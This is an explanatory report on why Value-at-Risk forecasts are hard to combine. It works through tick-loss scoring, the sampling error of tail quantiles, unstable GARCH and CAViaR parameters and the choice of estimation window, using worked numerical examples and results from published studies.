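# Why Value-at-Risk forecasts are hard to combine: few tail observations, unstable parameters and noisy weights

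## Value-at-Risk, how it is scored, and the argument for combining forecasts

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the threshold that a portfolio's return over a given horizon, usually one day, should fall below with only a small, stated probability. Banks developed it after the financial disasters of the early 1990s. In 1995 an amendment to the Basel accord, the international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, let them compute it with models of their choice, as long as the forecasts held up against later returns. Many models followed, and a risk manager who runs several gets different estimates of the same threshold and has to pick one or combine them.

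If a portfolio worth $10 million has a VaR for tomorrow of −2.4% at a coverage level of 1%, the forecast is a 1% chance of a return of −2.4% or worse, which is a loss of at least $240,000. The coverage level, written α, is this probability. The day counts as an exceedance if the portfolio returns −3.1%, but not if it returns −2.3%. Formally, the VaR for day t is the number q for which the probability that the return r is at or below q, given everything known on day t − 1, equals α. The threshold therefore changes from day to day as markets become more or less volatile. If the forecasts are correct, exceedances at the 1% level occur on one day in a hundred on average, or two to three times in a trading year of 250 days.

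Losses can exceed Value-at-Risk forecasts far more often than the coverage level implies. Chiriac and Pohlmeier (2010), in *How Risky is the Value at Risk?*, cite the third quarter of 2007, when JPMorgan Chase reported 5 exceedances, Credit Suisse 7 and UBS 16. At a coverage level of 1%, the expected number is 0.63 per quarter.

Papers differ in the sign they give VaR. This report treats VaR as a return, so it is a negative number, and a lower VaR is more cautious. Taylor and Wang (2025) do the same in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*. Other works, such as *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (He and Rachev, 2026), count losses as positive and quote a confidence level instead of a coverage level. A 97.5% VaR of 2% under that convention is the same forecast as a 2.5% VaR of −2% in this report.

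### Scoring a quantile that nobody observes

Tomorrow evening the risk manager will know the return. She will not know what its 1% quantile was, then or ever. Comparing two VaR forecasts therefore takes a loss function that needs only the forecast and the return, and whose expected value is smallest when the forecast equals the true quantile. The tick loss, also called quantile loss, has this property:

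L = (α − 1{r ≤ q})(r − q)

The term 1{r ≤ q} equals 1 on an exceedance and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.01 and a forecast q of −2.4%, a return of −1.4% is one percentage point above the forecast and gives a penalty of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A return of −3.4% is one point below the forecast and gives a penalty of (0.01 − 1) × (−1) = 0.99, which is 99 times as large for an error of the same size.

This lopsidedness makes the expected loss lowest when the forecast is at the right quantile. Suppose the risk manager lowers every forecast by a small amount d. The loss rises by 0.01d on each ordinary day and falls by 0.99d on each exceedance. If exceedances come on exactly one day in a hundred, the 99 ordinary days add 0.99d, the one exceedance subtracts 0.99d, and the total loss stays the same. If exceedances are more frequent, lowering the forecasts reduces the total loss; if they are less frequent, raising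 the forecasts does. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is F(q) − α, where F is the distribution function of the return, and it is zero where F(q) = α.

### Expected shortfall and the joint score

VaR does not measure how bad an exceedance is. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of −2.4% even though one typically loses 2.6% on the days that breach it and the other loses 9%. Expected shortfall (ES) measures this severity as the average return on the days when the return falls below the VaR. Its use at the 2.5% level spread after the Basel III accord made it central to the capital rules. Switching from the 1% VaR to the 2.5% ES hardly matters for normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1%, because the two are −2.33% and −2.34%, but the difference grows when the tails are fatter.

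No loss function can rank ES forecasts on their own. To keep the numbers simple, this example takes ES as the average of the worst half of outcomes. Portfolio A returns −1% for certain, and portfolio B returns −2% with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise, so ES is −1% for both. A loss function that worked for ES alone would have its lowest expected value at a forecast of −1% under both A and B. The same forecast would then minimise the expected loss under a coin toss between A and B, because that expected loss is the average of the other two. But the ES of the coin toss is −1.25%.

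Fissler and Ziegel found the way round this in 2016, with a family of scores that rank VaR and ES forecasts as a pair. For a VaR forecast v and an ES forecast e, the member of the family that recent studies mostly use is

S = 1{r ≤ v}(v − r)/(−αe) + v/e + log(−e) − 1

For a fixed e, this score is the tick loss divided by −αe, plus terms that do not contain v, so the best v is still the true quantile. At that v, the expected score is ES/e + log(−e) − 1, where ES is the true value, and it is smallest at e = ES. He and Rachev use the score under the name FZ0. Taylor and Wang use a version derived from the asymmetric Laplace distribution, which differs only by a constant and so ranks forecasts identically.

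The score builds up unevenly across days. With α at 1%, v at −2.4% and e at −3%, an ordinary day scores about 0.9, while a day with a return of −3.4% scores about 34.2.

### The models that go into a pool

Historical simulation is the simplest way to estimate VaR. Cipollini, Gallo and Palandri (2023), in *Modeling and evaluating conditional quantile dynamics in VaR forecasts*, describe it as the empirical quantile of a rolling window of past returns. With 250 days and a coverage level of 1%, that quantile is the second or third worst return in the window. ES is the average of the returns below that quantile. Every day in the window counts equally until it drops out, so the forecast reacts slowly when market conditions change.

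GARCH models (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) react faster because they forecast volatility first. In the basic version tomorrow's variance is

σ² = ω + a × (today's return)² + b × (today's variance)

and the VaR is the square root of that variance times a quantile of the standardised shock. Suppose ω is 0.02, a is 0.08 and b is 0.90, today's variance is 1, and today's return is −3%. Tomorrow's variance is then 0.02 + 0.72 + 0.90 = 1.64, and its square root is 1.28%. With normal shocks the 1% quantile is −2.33 and the VaR comes to −2.98%. Student-t shocks have fatter tails. With five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, their 1% quantile is −2.61 and the VaR is −3.34%. So two models that agree completely about volatility can still differ by a third of a percentage point.

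Filtered historical simulation keeps the GARCH volatility but drops the assumed distribution. It divides each past return by the volatility estimated for that day, takes the empirical quantile of the results, and multiplies that quantile by the volatility forecast for tomorrow.

Extreme value theory replaces that empirical quantile with a curve fitted only to the tail, so moderately bad days help to estimate losses on the very bad ones. Chiriac and Pohlmeier fitted theirs to the largest 9% of losses. In a sample of 1,000 days, that is 90 observations, whereas only 10 lie beyond the 1% quantile. The drawback is that the method has to assume a shape for the tail.

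Engle and Manganelli's *CAViaR* (conditional autoregressive Value-at-Risk) models the quantile itself as an autoregressive process, without modelling volatility. Tomorrow's VaR depends on today's VaR and, in a common version, on the size of today's return. Quantile regression estimates the coefficients by minimising the tick loss over past days.

These few ideas produce large pools of methods, since each volatility equation can be paired with several shock distributions and several kinds of data. Taylor and Wang assembled 90 methods, 54 of them GARCH models or close relatives. Some use only daily returns, while others use the range between the day's high and low prices or the variance of five-minute returns.

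### The argument for pooling

With several plausible forecasts on the table, averaging them looks like common sense, and the literature offers a specific argument for it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A quantile with a small coverage level depends on few observations.
2. The estimated parameters of risk models are unstable over time.
3. Different models err in different ways.

The conclusion is that a combined forecast is more robust than a single one.

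In *Are news important to predict large losses?*, Bernardi, Catania and Petrella (2014) forecast five-minute returns for nineteen sectors of the STOXX Europe 600 share index with GARCH-family models, some of which included counts of words in news headlines. They then applied the model confidence set, a sequence of tests that removes the significantly worse forecasts. This usually leaves many models that the tests cannot tell apart, so they had to decide how to use the remaining models. They wrote that combining is beneficial because VaR is "sensitive to the few observations below the quantile estimate", and that it can also make forecasts more robust because "estimated model parameters are particularly unstable over time".

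They credit only the point about few observations to Giacomini and Komunjer (2005), *Evaluation and combination of conditional quantile forecasts*, and add the point about parameters themselves. The abstract of the 2005 paper instead bases combination on an encompassing test, which checks whether one forecast makes another redundant. If the test rejects redundancy, there is a basis for combining the two. A 2002 version with the same title bases combination on neither forecast having superior predictive ability. This argument supports combining forecasts that contain different information, and it would apply equally to a quantile with plenty of data around it.

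Bernardi and colleagues also criticise the 2005 paper for relying on the tick loss, which they think penalises returns far from the forecast too lightly. But the formula they give for their own loss is the tick loss divided by the number of days, so the two differ only in scale.

Chiriac and Pohlmeier point out that a short window is less likely to contain any extreme outcome. In their tests, two years of data were enough before the crisis of 2007, but forecasts during the crisis improved when the window reached back to the crash of October 1987. Having few observations and unstable parameters makes each forecast noisy, but it doesn't follow that averaging removes the noise. Two models fitted to the same 1,000 days see the same ten worst days, and if those days happen to be mild, both VaR forecasts will tend to understate the risk.

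The conclusion therefore depends on the models making different errors, and the support for this is mostly general. Bernardi and colleagues say that each model is only a local approximation of the process that generates returns, and that none is always best. Taylor and Wang compare a combination to a portfolio that diversifies the risk of having picked a poor forecast. Chiriac and Pohlmeier describe a trade-off that gives a more concrete reason. RiskMetrics, a volatility formula from the bank J.P. Morgan, fixes its one parameter at 0.94, so it has no estimation error but may describe the market wrongly. A long-memory GARCH model, in which shocks to volatility fade very slowly, can follow the data more closely, but its key parameter needs a long window of data to estimate well. The first forecast's errors come mainly from a wrong formula and the second's from poor estimation, so averaging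 them can help much more than averaging two GARCH models that differ only in the assumed shape of the shock distribution.

A combined forecast is "robust" in a specific sense when the weights are non-negative and sum to one, as they do in the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues. The combined VaR then always lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts, so it avoids being the worst forecast in the pool on a given day. However, it cannot be a good forecast on a day when every model in the pool is too optimistic.

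They also had more frequent data than most risk managers. Each trading day had about 95 five-minute returns, so they had roughly one exceedance a day at the 1% level. Someone forecasting daily returns waits months between exceedances.

### The same few days again

An equal-weight average needs no past data. For any other weights, the natural basis is the forecasts' past tick losses. Suppose forecast A always puts the VaR at −2.0% and forecast B at −2.5%, with α at 1%. On a day when the return is above both, A's tick loss is lower than B's by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, whether the return is +3% or −1%. On a day when the return is below both, A's tick loss is higher by 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, however far the return fell.

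Suppose 250 days pass with no return between −2.5% and −2.0%. If two of the days are exceedances, A's total tick loss is 0.25 lower than B's, and if three are, it is 0.25 higher. Weights that minimise the tick loss over the year, restricted to be non-negative and to sum to one, therefore give everything to A in the first case and everything to B in the second. One exceedance moves the entire weight from one model to the other, although the number expected from a correct model, 2.5, is halfway between the two cases. Bayer (2017) warns that without these restrictions, quantile regression on two highly correlated forecasts can produce a large positive weight on one and a large negative weight on the other, a combination that fits past data but fails on new data.

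Tests of the combined forecast rely on the same few tail observations. Some count exceedances directly. Bernardi and colleagues chose the model confidence set partly to make their results less sensitive to the low number of expected exceedances, but the procedure compares average tick losses, and for A and B those averages depend on whether the year had two bad days or three. Waiting another year for fresh data will give a risk manager only two or three more bad days to test the forecast on.

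## Why a one-per-cent quantile is estimated with so much error

The first premise of the argument for pooling is that a quantile with a small coverage level depends on few observations. Historical simulation is a natural place to check this, and it is also common in practice. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) cites a study in which 60% of the US banks examined used it. We first assume that returns are independent and come from one distribution. This is the best case, because a forecaster who also has to track changing volatility faces further errors.

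### The variance of a sample quantile

With n past returns, the large-sample variance of the sample quantile is

α(1 − α) / (n f(q)²)

where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the density of returns at q, meaning the probability per unit of return in that neighbourhood.

Among n past returns, the number at or below the true α-quantile q is binomial with mean nα and variance nα(1 − α). The fraction at or below q therefore has variance α(1 − α)/n. This variance measures error in probability, but the risk manager needs the error in return. Dividing an error in probability by the density at q, which is the slope of the distribution function there, converts it into an error in return.

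In a sample of 250 daily returns from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, the number of returns below the true 1% VaR of −2.33% averages 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.57. The fraction of returns below it therefore has a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points, or 0.0063. The density at the true VaR is 0.0267 per percentage point of return. Dividing 0.0063 by 0.0267 gives a standard error for the VaR estimate of 0.24 percentage points, about 10% of VaR.

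The 1% quantile has three times the standard error of the median, 0.24 percentage points against 0.08, because the density is much lower in the tail. The fraction of observations falling below a threshold varies more at the median, where α(1 − α) is 0.25, than at the 1% quantile, where it is 0.0099. That difference alone would make the 1% quantile five times as precise. But the density at the median is 0.399, fifteen times as high as at the 1% quantile. Moving the threshold by 0.1 percentage points therefore covers 4% of the distribution at the median but only 0.27% at the 1% quantile.

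Fatter tails make the density at the quantile even smaller. The table compares normal returns with Student-t returns with 4 degrees of freedom, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1%.

| Returns | Days | Expected exceedances | True 1% VaR | Standard error (points) | Standard error (share of VaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 2.5 | −2.33% | 0.24 | 10% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 10 | −2.33% | 0.12 | 5% |
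| Student-t, 4 d.f. | 250 | 2.5 | −2.65% | 0.51 | 19% |
| Student-t, 4 d.f. | 1,000 | 10 | −2.65% | 0.26 | 10% |

Reducing the relative error for Student-t returns to 5% would take about 3,700 days of data, or fifteen years. Estimating a less extreme quantile also reduces the error, by an amount that depends on the tail. With 250 days, moving from the 1% to the 5% quantile lowers the relative error from 10% to 8% for normal returns and from 19% to 12% for Student-t returns.

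Danielsson and Zhou use a version of the formula for power-law tails, where the probability of a return below −x falls in proportion to x^(−ν) and ν is the tail index. The relative standard error is then about 1/(ν√(nα)), which depends only on the thickness of the tail and the expected number of exceedances, nα. For a Student-t distribution the tail index equals the degrees of freedom, so ν = 4 and 2.5 expected exceedances give 16%. The table's 19% is higher because the distribution does not quite follow a power law at the 1% quantile.

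### What one bad day does to the estimate

Bernardi and colleagues gave sensitivity to a few observations as a reason for combining forecasts, and this sensitivity can be calculated. Adding one return below the quantile to the sample lowers the estimate by about (1 − α)/(n f(q)), while adding one above it raises the estimate by α/(n f(q)). At a coverage level of 1%, the first effect is 99 times the second. With 250 normal returns, an extra bad day lowers the VaR by 0.15 percentage points, about 6% of its value, while an extra ordinary day raises it by 0.0015 percentage points. For a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, an extra bad day lowers the VaR by 12%.

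The size of a loss beyond the quantile does not affect historical-simulation VaR. If the worst return in the window had been −20% instead of −4%, the VaR would be the same, but ES would change. In He and Rachev's calculation, ES is the average of the worst returns, with a fractional weight on the last one. For 250 days and 1%, that is the sum of the worst two returns and half of the third, divided by 2.5, so the larger crash would lower ES by 16/2.5 = 6.4 percentage points. A GARCH forecast also depends on the size of the loss. In the earlier GARCH example with normal shocks, a −4% return today puts tomorrow's 1% VaR at −3.45%, and a −20% return puts it at −13.3%.

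The size of a crash has little effect on a historical-simulation VaR, but the VaR can change sharply when a crash enters or leaves the window. Suppose the five worst returns of the past 250 days are −6.0%, −4.1%, −3.2%, −2.6% and −2.4%, and the VaR is the third worst, −3.2%. The next day, the −6.0% return drops out of the window and an ordinary return replaces it. The third-worst return is now −2.6%, so the VaR on a $10 million portfolio falls overnight from $320,000 to $260,000, only because a year-old loss left the window.

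In a sample this small, even the definition of a sample quantile affects the estimate. The formula in Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), *Extremal Quantile Regression*, rounds 2.5 down and picks the second-worst return. Inverting the empirical distribution function, as He and Rachev do, picks the third-worst. R's default rule interpolates between the third and the fourth. In the example, the three rules give −4.1%, −3.2% and −2.9%, although the data and the model are the same.

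### Noise alone adds exceedances

Errors in the estimated quantile raise the average exceedance rate above one per cent, even when errors in the two directions balance out. This is because the distribution function is convex in the lower tail, which means it gets steeper towards the centre. An estimate that is too high therefore adds more exceedances than an equally large error on the low side removes.

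With 250 normal returns, one standard error either side of −2.33% is −2.09% and −2.56%. The probability of a return below the first is 1.83%, and below the second 0.52%. They average 1.18%, although the two estimates average out at the true VaR. The general approximation for an unbiased estimate is

average exceedance rate ≈ α + ½ f′(q) × variance of the estimate

where f′(q) is the slope of the density, 0.062 here. The second term comes to 0.17 percentage points, so the rate is about 1.17%. For Student-t returns with 4 degrees of freedom it is a little over 1.2%.

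In historical simulation, if returns are independent, the next one falls below the r-th worst of the last n with probability exactly r/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. With 250 past returns, that probability is 3/251, or 1.20%, for the third worst and 0.80% for the second worst, so no whole number r gives 1%.

Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, measured the effect at the 5% level. They took 4,000 daily returns on the NASDAQ-100 index from 1999 to 2014, split them into blocks of 50 days, estimated VaR on each block and counted exceedances in the next. The exceedance rate was 6.9% for the sample quantile and 6.1% for a normal formula using the block's mean and standard deviation. Some of this excess comes from fat tails and changing volatility, so they repeated the exercise on simulated normal data, which has neither. Over 10,000 repetitions, the rates averaged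 6.7% for the sample quantile and 5.7% for the normal formula. Even a forecaster who correctly assumes that returns are normal therefore gets about 14% more exceedances than intended with 50 days of data.

Their remedy for normal returns is to replace the normal quantile with a Student-t quantile with n − 1 degrees of freedom and multiply it by √((n + 1)/n). *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) compares this to the adjustment statisticians make to a confidence interval when the variance is unknown. With 50 days of data, the multiplier changes from −1.645 to −1.693, and the simulated exceedance rate becomes 5.0%. The corrected VaR is deliberately set lower than the best estimate of the quantile. With little data, a forecast therefore cannot both be an unbiased estimate of the quantile and have the right exceedance rate.

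These rates are averages over many samples, and a bank has only one. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that with 1,000 days of data, the exceedance probability of a VaR estimate can be as high as 1.62% before a 95% test could distinguish the estimate from the true VaR. That figure relies on a linear approximation. Without the approximation, it is nearly 2% for a tail index of 4.

### Why the normal approximation fails

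The normal approximation behind a quantile's standard error is accurate only when the expected number of exceedances, nα, is large. With 250 days of returns, a risk manager expects only 2.5 exceedances of the 1% quantile, and in about 8% of such samples no return falls below the true quantile. The number of exceedances cannot fall below zero, which is only 1.6 standard deviations below its mean, so its distribution is skewed, and so is the distribution of the quantile estimate.

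Chernozhukov (2005), in *Extremal quantile regression*, derived what happens when nα settles at a fixed number k while the sample grows. His results cover quantile regression, and a plain sample quantile is the case without explanatory variables. When the tail follows a power law with index ν, the ratio of the estimated to the true quantile behaves like

(k / G)^(1/ν)

where G is the sum of k independent exponential waiting times, each with mean 1. For k = 3 and ν = 4, G lies between 0.82 and 6.30 in 90% of samples. The estimate then runs from 17% too mild to 38% too severe. A normal approximation would make the two margins equal.

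*Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2009) compared the normal and extreme-value approximations with the actual distribution of the estimate, using 10,000 simulated samples of 200 observations from the Cauchy distribution. The extreme-value law was much closer with 5 or 40 expected observations below the quantile, and the normal law was as close only at 60. This is a hard test, because the Cauchy distribution has a tail index of 1 and is far more extreme than stock returns. Chernozhukov and colleagues later suggested 30 expected observations as a rule of thumb for using the normal law, and noted that 15 to 20 was enough in some experiments. At the 1% level, 30 expected exceedances require 3,000 trading days, or twelve years. He and Rachev use 756 days and a coverage level of 2.5% in their main analysis, which gives a historical simulation about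 19 expected exceedances.

In a quantile regression, the scarcity of tail data depends on the expected number of exceedances, nα, divided by the number of coefficients. Chernozhukov and colleagues regress 1,738 daily returns on Citigroup stock from 2009 to 2015 on the previous day's gains and losses on Citigroup and two share indices, which gives seven coefficients including the intercept. At the 1% level they have 17.4 expected exceedances, or 2.5 per coefficient, the same as a single year of daily data provides for a plain quantile. Below the 5% level, confidence intervals based on the normal distribution were often narrower than the extreme-value ones, so standard software output would have overstated the precision of the coefficients.

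The extreme-value theory used here allows for dependence between days but assumes that extreme events do not cluster, meaning that a crash must not make another crash the next day much more likely. The paper calls the plausibility of this assumption "an empirical matter". It is doubtful for raw stock returns, since high volatility tends to persist, and ten exceedances in one bad month carry less information than ten spread over four years.

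### Interval widths for real and simulated returns

Danielsson and Zhou measured this error for liquid shares on the three main American exchanges from 1926 to 2014. They split each stock's history into non-overlapping samples and estimated the 1% VaR on each by historical simulation. To see how much the estimate could vary, they rebuilt each sample many times from randomly drawn blocks of consecutive days. They also simulated 20 million samples from Student-t distributions, where the true VaR is known. The table gives 99% intervals for the estimates, as multiples of the sample's own estimate for the stocks and of the true VaR for the simulations.

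| Data | 300 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| US stocks, resampled in blocks | 0.65 to 1.49 | 0.74 to 1.35 |
| Simulated Student-t, tail index 5 | 0.72 to 1.70 | 0.82 to 1.29 |
| Simulated Student-t, tail index 2.5 | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.74 to 1.51 |

With 5,000 days, or twenty years, the interval for the stocks was still 0.84 to 1.20.

The upper limit of 1.49 for 300 days is probably too low, because resampling cannot produce a return worse than the worst one in the sample. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, is not consistent for extreme quantiles. An earlier version of the paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2016), includes a simulation with a tail index of 3, close to the stocks' average of 3.31. Its interval for 300 days is 0.65 to 2.16, so the lower limit matches the resampled one but the upper limit is far higher.

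In the same version, with a tail index of 4 and 300 days of data, the variance formula gives a relative standard error of 18% and the simulation gives 21%. With ten years of data, both give 6%. The formula's main weakness in small samples is that a normal interval based on it is symmetric. The simulated 99% interval for 300 days is 0.69 to 1.85, whereas a normal interval centred on the true value, with the simulated standard error, would be 0.46 to 1.54. The normal interval would exaggerate the risk of a very low estimate and miss the highest ones.

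Danielsson and Zhou went further than their own numbers support when they concluded in 2016 that risk forecasts at common sample sizes are "virtually indistinguishable from random noise". An error of 20% is large for a capital requirement, but volatility can easily double or triple between a calm year and a crisis, and an estimate with a 20% error would still show that increase.

ES is usually harder to estimate than VaR at the same coverage level because it averages over the part of the tail where returns are most erratic. In the large-sample theory in Danielsson and Zhou, its relative variance is three times as large for a tail index of 4. ES at the 2.5% level of the Basel rules has a variance only 20% above that of the 1% VaR. In the 2016 simulations with 300 days, ES had the smaller standard error, at 19% compared with 21% for VaR.

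### Borrowing information from other days

Most models in a modern pool estimate the VaR from more than the second- or third-worst return. A normal model, for example, estimates the mean and standard deviation from all 250 days and multiplies the standard deviation by −2.33. If returns are normal, the standard error of this VaR is 5%, half that of the sample quantile, and noise raises the exceedance rate only from 1% to about 1.05%. The first premise of the pooling argument is therefore false as stated for such a forecast, because every day in the window contributes to it.

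Assuming a shape for the return distribution causes bias if the shape is wrong. If returns have a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the normal model's estimate converges to −2.33%, while the true VaR is −2.65%. The estimate is 12% too mild, and the exceedance rate is 1.5% however much data the forecaster collects. Whether this is worse than historical simulation depends on the sample size. With 250 days, the sample quantile has a standard error of 19% of the true VaR, so the normal model may well be more accurate. With 1,000 days, the standard error falls to 10% and the normal model no longer has an advantage.

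GARCH models also use data from outside the tail, since they use every day to estimate how volatility responds to returns. Filtered historical simulation still relies on the second or third worst of 250 standardised shocks to estimate the tail of the shock distribution, so it does not reduce the tail's sampling error. A Student-t GARCH model instead estimates the tail from all the shocks, but the estimate can be biased if the real tail has another shape.

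Extreme value theory stands in between, extrapolating from a moderate quantile with an estimated tail index. Suppose the tail is an exact power law with index 4, and the forecaster fits it to the worst 9% of 1,000 days, the share that Chiriac and Pohlmeier used. The forecast then combines the error in the 9% quantile with the error in the tail index, which the extrapolation multiplies by the logarithm of 9. The relative standard error of the 1% VaR is 6.4%, compared with 7.9% for the sample quantile under the same power law. Using 90 observations instead of 10 lowers the error by only a fifth, because most of the additional information is used to estimate the tail index.

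The tail is also unlikely to follow an exact power law. In the Citigroup data, the uncorrected estimate of the tail index was 3.0 from the worst 1% of observations, 2.3 from the worst 5% and 2.2 from the worst 10%. According to Chernozhukov and colleagues, moving the cut-off towards the centre reduces the variance of the estimate but increases its bias. Even after a correction for bias, the 90% interval for the index at the 5% cut-off ran from 2.2 to 4.0. Under a pure power law, that interval would put the 1% quantile between 1.5 and 2.1 times the 5% quantile.

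The two approaches can give very different estimates. Ordinary quantile regression for the 0.5% quantile of Citigroup's return gave a coefficient of −2.2 on the previous day's loss in the same stock, while extrapolation from the 5% quantile gave −4.8. The coefficients on the previous day's loss in the financial-sector index were −1.0 and +1.1, respectively. Ordinary quantile regression had to fit seven coefficients with about nine expected observations beyond the quantile, and extrapolation depended on the tail model being right.

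For models with changing volatility, a fixed formula cannot give the standard error, because the effect of a parameter error varies from day to day. Christoffersen and Gonçalves (2005), in *Estimation Risk in Financial Risk Management*, therefore used a resampling method that accounts for parameter estimation error to construct confidence bands around individual VaR and ES forecasts. The general idea is to simulate alternative return histories, re-estimate the model on each, and measure how much the forecast changes.

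The GARCH example shows why the band has to be specific to the day. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.90, the VaR after a shock of −3% was −2.98%. If the estimates had been 0.05 and 0.93, it would have been −2.75%, about 8% smaller. With 0.11 and 0.87, it would have been −3.19%, about 7% larger. But after an ordinary return of −1%, all three pairs give a variance of 1 and a VaR of −2.33%, so the same errors in the parameters don't change the forecast.

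## Why the parameters of risk models change when they are re-estimated

The argument for pooling also depends on the estimated parameters of risk models being unstable over time. Risk managers regularly re-estimate their models on a rolling window, so the estimates always change. These changes matter to the extent that they affect the forecast.

A GARCH model estimated in two different years could have coefficients of 0.05 on the squared return and 0.94 on the past variance in one year (model A), and 0.10 and 0.88 in the other (model B). Suppose both versions have normal shocks, a long-run variance of 1 and a variance of 1 today. If today's return is −4%, A's forecast of tomorrow's variance is 0.01 + 0.80 + 0.94 = 1.75, which gives a 1% VaR of −3.08%. B's variance forecast is 0.02 + 1.60 + 0.88 = 2.50, which gives a VaR of −3.68%, a difference of $60,000 on a $10 million portfolio. If today's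 return is zero, the VaR forecasts are −2.27% and −2.21%, so the change in the coefficients has little effect until there is a large return.

### Noise, a changed market or a wrong model

Estimates from different windows would differ even if the true coefficients never changed, because each window is a different sample. If the coefficient on the squared return has a standard error of 0.02, two estimates from non-overlapping windows will differ by more than 0.055 about one time in twenty. Estimates of 0.05 and 0.10 are therefore weak evidence that the market has changed. More data reduces this noise, and so does a model with fewer parameters. Combining forecasts reduces it only if they draw on different data or use the same data differently. If the true variance is constant, the average of a variance estimate from the last 500 days and one from the last 1,000 is only as precise as an estimate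 from 800 days, so the 1,000-day estimate alone is more precise.

When the market itself has changed, old data makes the estimate worse. The remedy is a shorter window, a weighting that favours recent days, or a model whose parameters can change. Forecasters who don't know whether a change has happened can hedge by averaging short-window and long-window forecasts, but the average will be partly out of date after every real change.

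Estimates can also move because the model is wrong. Share prices often become more volatile after a fall than after a rise of the same size. Suppose the true coefficient on the squared return is constant at 0.15 after falls and 0.03 after rises. A GARCH model with a single coefficient will give an estimate of roughly 0.09 if falls and rises contribute equally to the large moves in the window, and roughly 0.12 if falls contribute three quarters. A longer window makes the estimate steadier, but it is still too low after falls and too high after rises. The proper remedy is to add a second coefficient. Pooling helps if another model in the pool has errors in the opposite direction, but not if all the models leave out the difference between falls and rises.

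In practice, it can be hard to tell a changed market from a wrong model. Boucher, Daníelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Models–at–Risk*, fitted a GARCH model with two regimes to the Dow Jones index from 1990 to 2011. The coefficients on the squared return and the past variance were 0.073 and 0.908 in one regime, and 0.006 and 0.105 in the other. Their switching probabilities imply that the average spell lasts 289 trading days in one regime and 149 in the other, and that about a third of 250-day windows would fall entirely within a single regime. A forecaster re-estimating an ordinary GARCH model would see its parameters change, even though every parameter of the two-regime process, including the switching probabilities, is constant.

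Boucher and colleagues also simulated markets where the true VaR is known. The relative error was 5–15% in the simplest case, with normal returns and 250 observations. It reached 200% with small samples from a process in which extreme returns make further extreme returns more likely.

### Fitting a model at the far quantile

CAViaR parameters are harder to pin down than GARCH parameters, because the tick loss gets most of its information from returns near the VaR. Gallo, Okhrin and Storti (2024), in *Dynamic Tail Risk Forecasting*, use the large-sample variance that Engle and Manganelli derived for these parameters. With a single parameter, and if conditions were the same every day, it would be

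α(1 − α) / (n f² g²)

where f is the density of returns at the VaR and g is the change in the VaR per unit change in the parameter. Apart from g, this is the variance of a sample quantile, so the low density in the tail makes the model's coefficients imprecise too.

A GARCH model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which uses every return to estimate volatility. This method can be compared directly with fitting by tick loss when shocks are normal and the VaR is −2.33 times the volatility, because the coefficient on the past variance then means the same thing in both. At the 1% level, the tick-loss estimate of that coefficient has at least 5.2 times the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate, or 2.3 times the standard error. A forecaster using tick loss would need about 5,200 days of returns to match the precision that maximum likelihood achieves with 1,000. At the 5% level, the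 variance is at least 3.3 times as large.

Fat tails narrow the gap, because extreme returns make estimates from a likelihood that assumes normal shocks less precise. If the shocks follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the variance at the 1% level is at least 3.7 times as large, instead of 5.2. The comparison also leaves out that the tick loss can be used to fit a tail that moves separately from volatility. A GARCH model with a fixed shock distribution will miss such movement, however precise its coefficients are.

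The numerical search used to estimate the parameters can add to the instability. Gallo and colleagues found that the result of minimising the tick loss depends strongly on where the search starts. A coefficient may therefore jump because the search has ended at a different local minimum, even if the data have barely changed. For each model, Gallo and colleagues evaluated 50,000 random sets of parameters and then ran a full search from each of the best ten. As they moved the window forward, they repeated this procedure only every 500 days and ran a quicker update every 50 days.

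### How much past data to use

A long window reduces noise but may include days that no longer resemble the present. Suppose returns are normally distributed, volatility rose 60 trading days ago and has been constant since, and the forecaster estimates volatility as the standard deviation of returns over the window. The table gives the root mean squared error of the resulting VaR, as a share of the true VaR, for a small and a large rise.

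| Window | Old volatility 10% below the new | Old volatility half the new |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 9% | 9% |
| 120 days | 8% | 22% |
| 250 days | 9% | 35% |
| 1,000 days | 10% | 46% |

After a small change, the choice of estimation window hardly matters, and including some old data even helps. Chiriac and Pohlmeier cite a similar result by Pesaran and Timmermann for linear models, where the best window generally includes data from before the change. After a large change, old data makes the forecasts much worse. The forecaster has to choose a window without knowing how large the change was.

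Chiriac and Pohlmeier compared estimation windows that ended on the day before the forecast but started in 1987, 1996, 2001 or 2005. They forecast the 1% VaR of three indices, each of 30 randomly chosen small, mid-sized or large US companies. In the calm period from January to mid-July 2007, the window made little difference for models with normal or Student-t shocks. For the GARCH model with an extreme-value tail, the exceedance rate on the small-company index was 0.69% with data from 1987 and 2.09% with data from 2005. But the period had only 143 days, so these rates correspond to one and three exceedances.

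The crisis period, from July 2007 to July 2009, had 510 days. The table shows exceedance rates for some of the methods, with normal shocks for RiskMetrics.

| Method | Companies | From 1987 | From 1996 | From 2001 | From 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, extreme-value tail | Small | 0.39% | 1.17% | 1.56% | 2.74% |
| GARCH, extreme-value tail | Mid-sized | 1.17% | 1.37% | 1.96% | 1.96% |
| GARCH, extreme-value tail | Large | 0.98% | 0.98% | 1.17% | 1.17% |
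| Historical simulation | Small | 12.15% | 10.39% | 7.64% | 6.86% |
| Historical simulation | Large | 8.82% | 8.03% | 7.25% | 7.05% |
| RiskMetrics, parameter estimated | Large | 3.13% | 3.13% | 3.13% | 9.21% |
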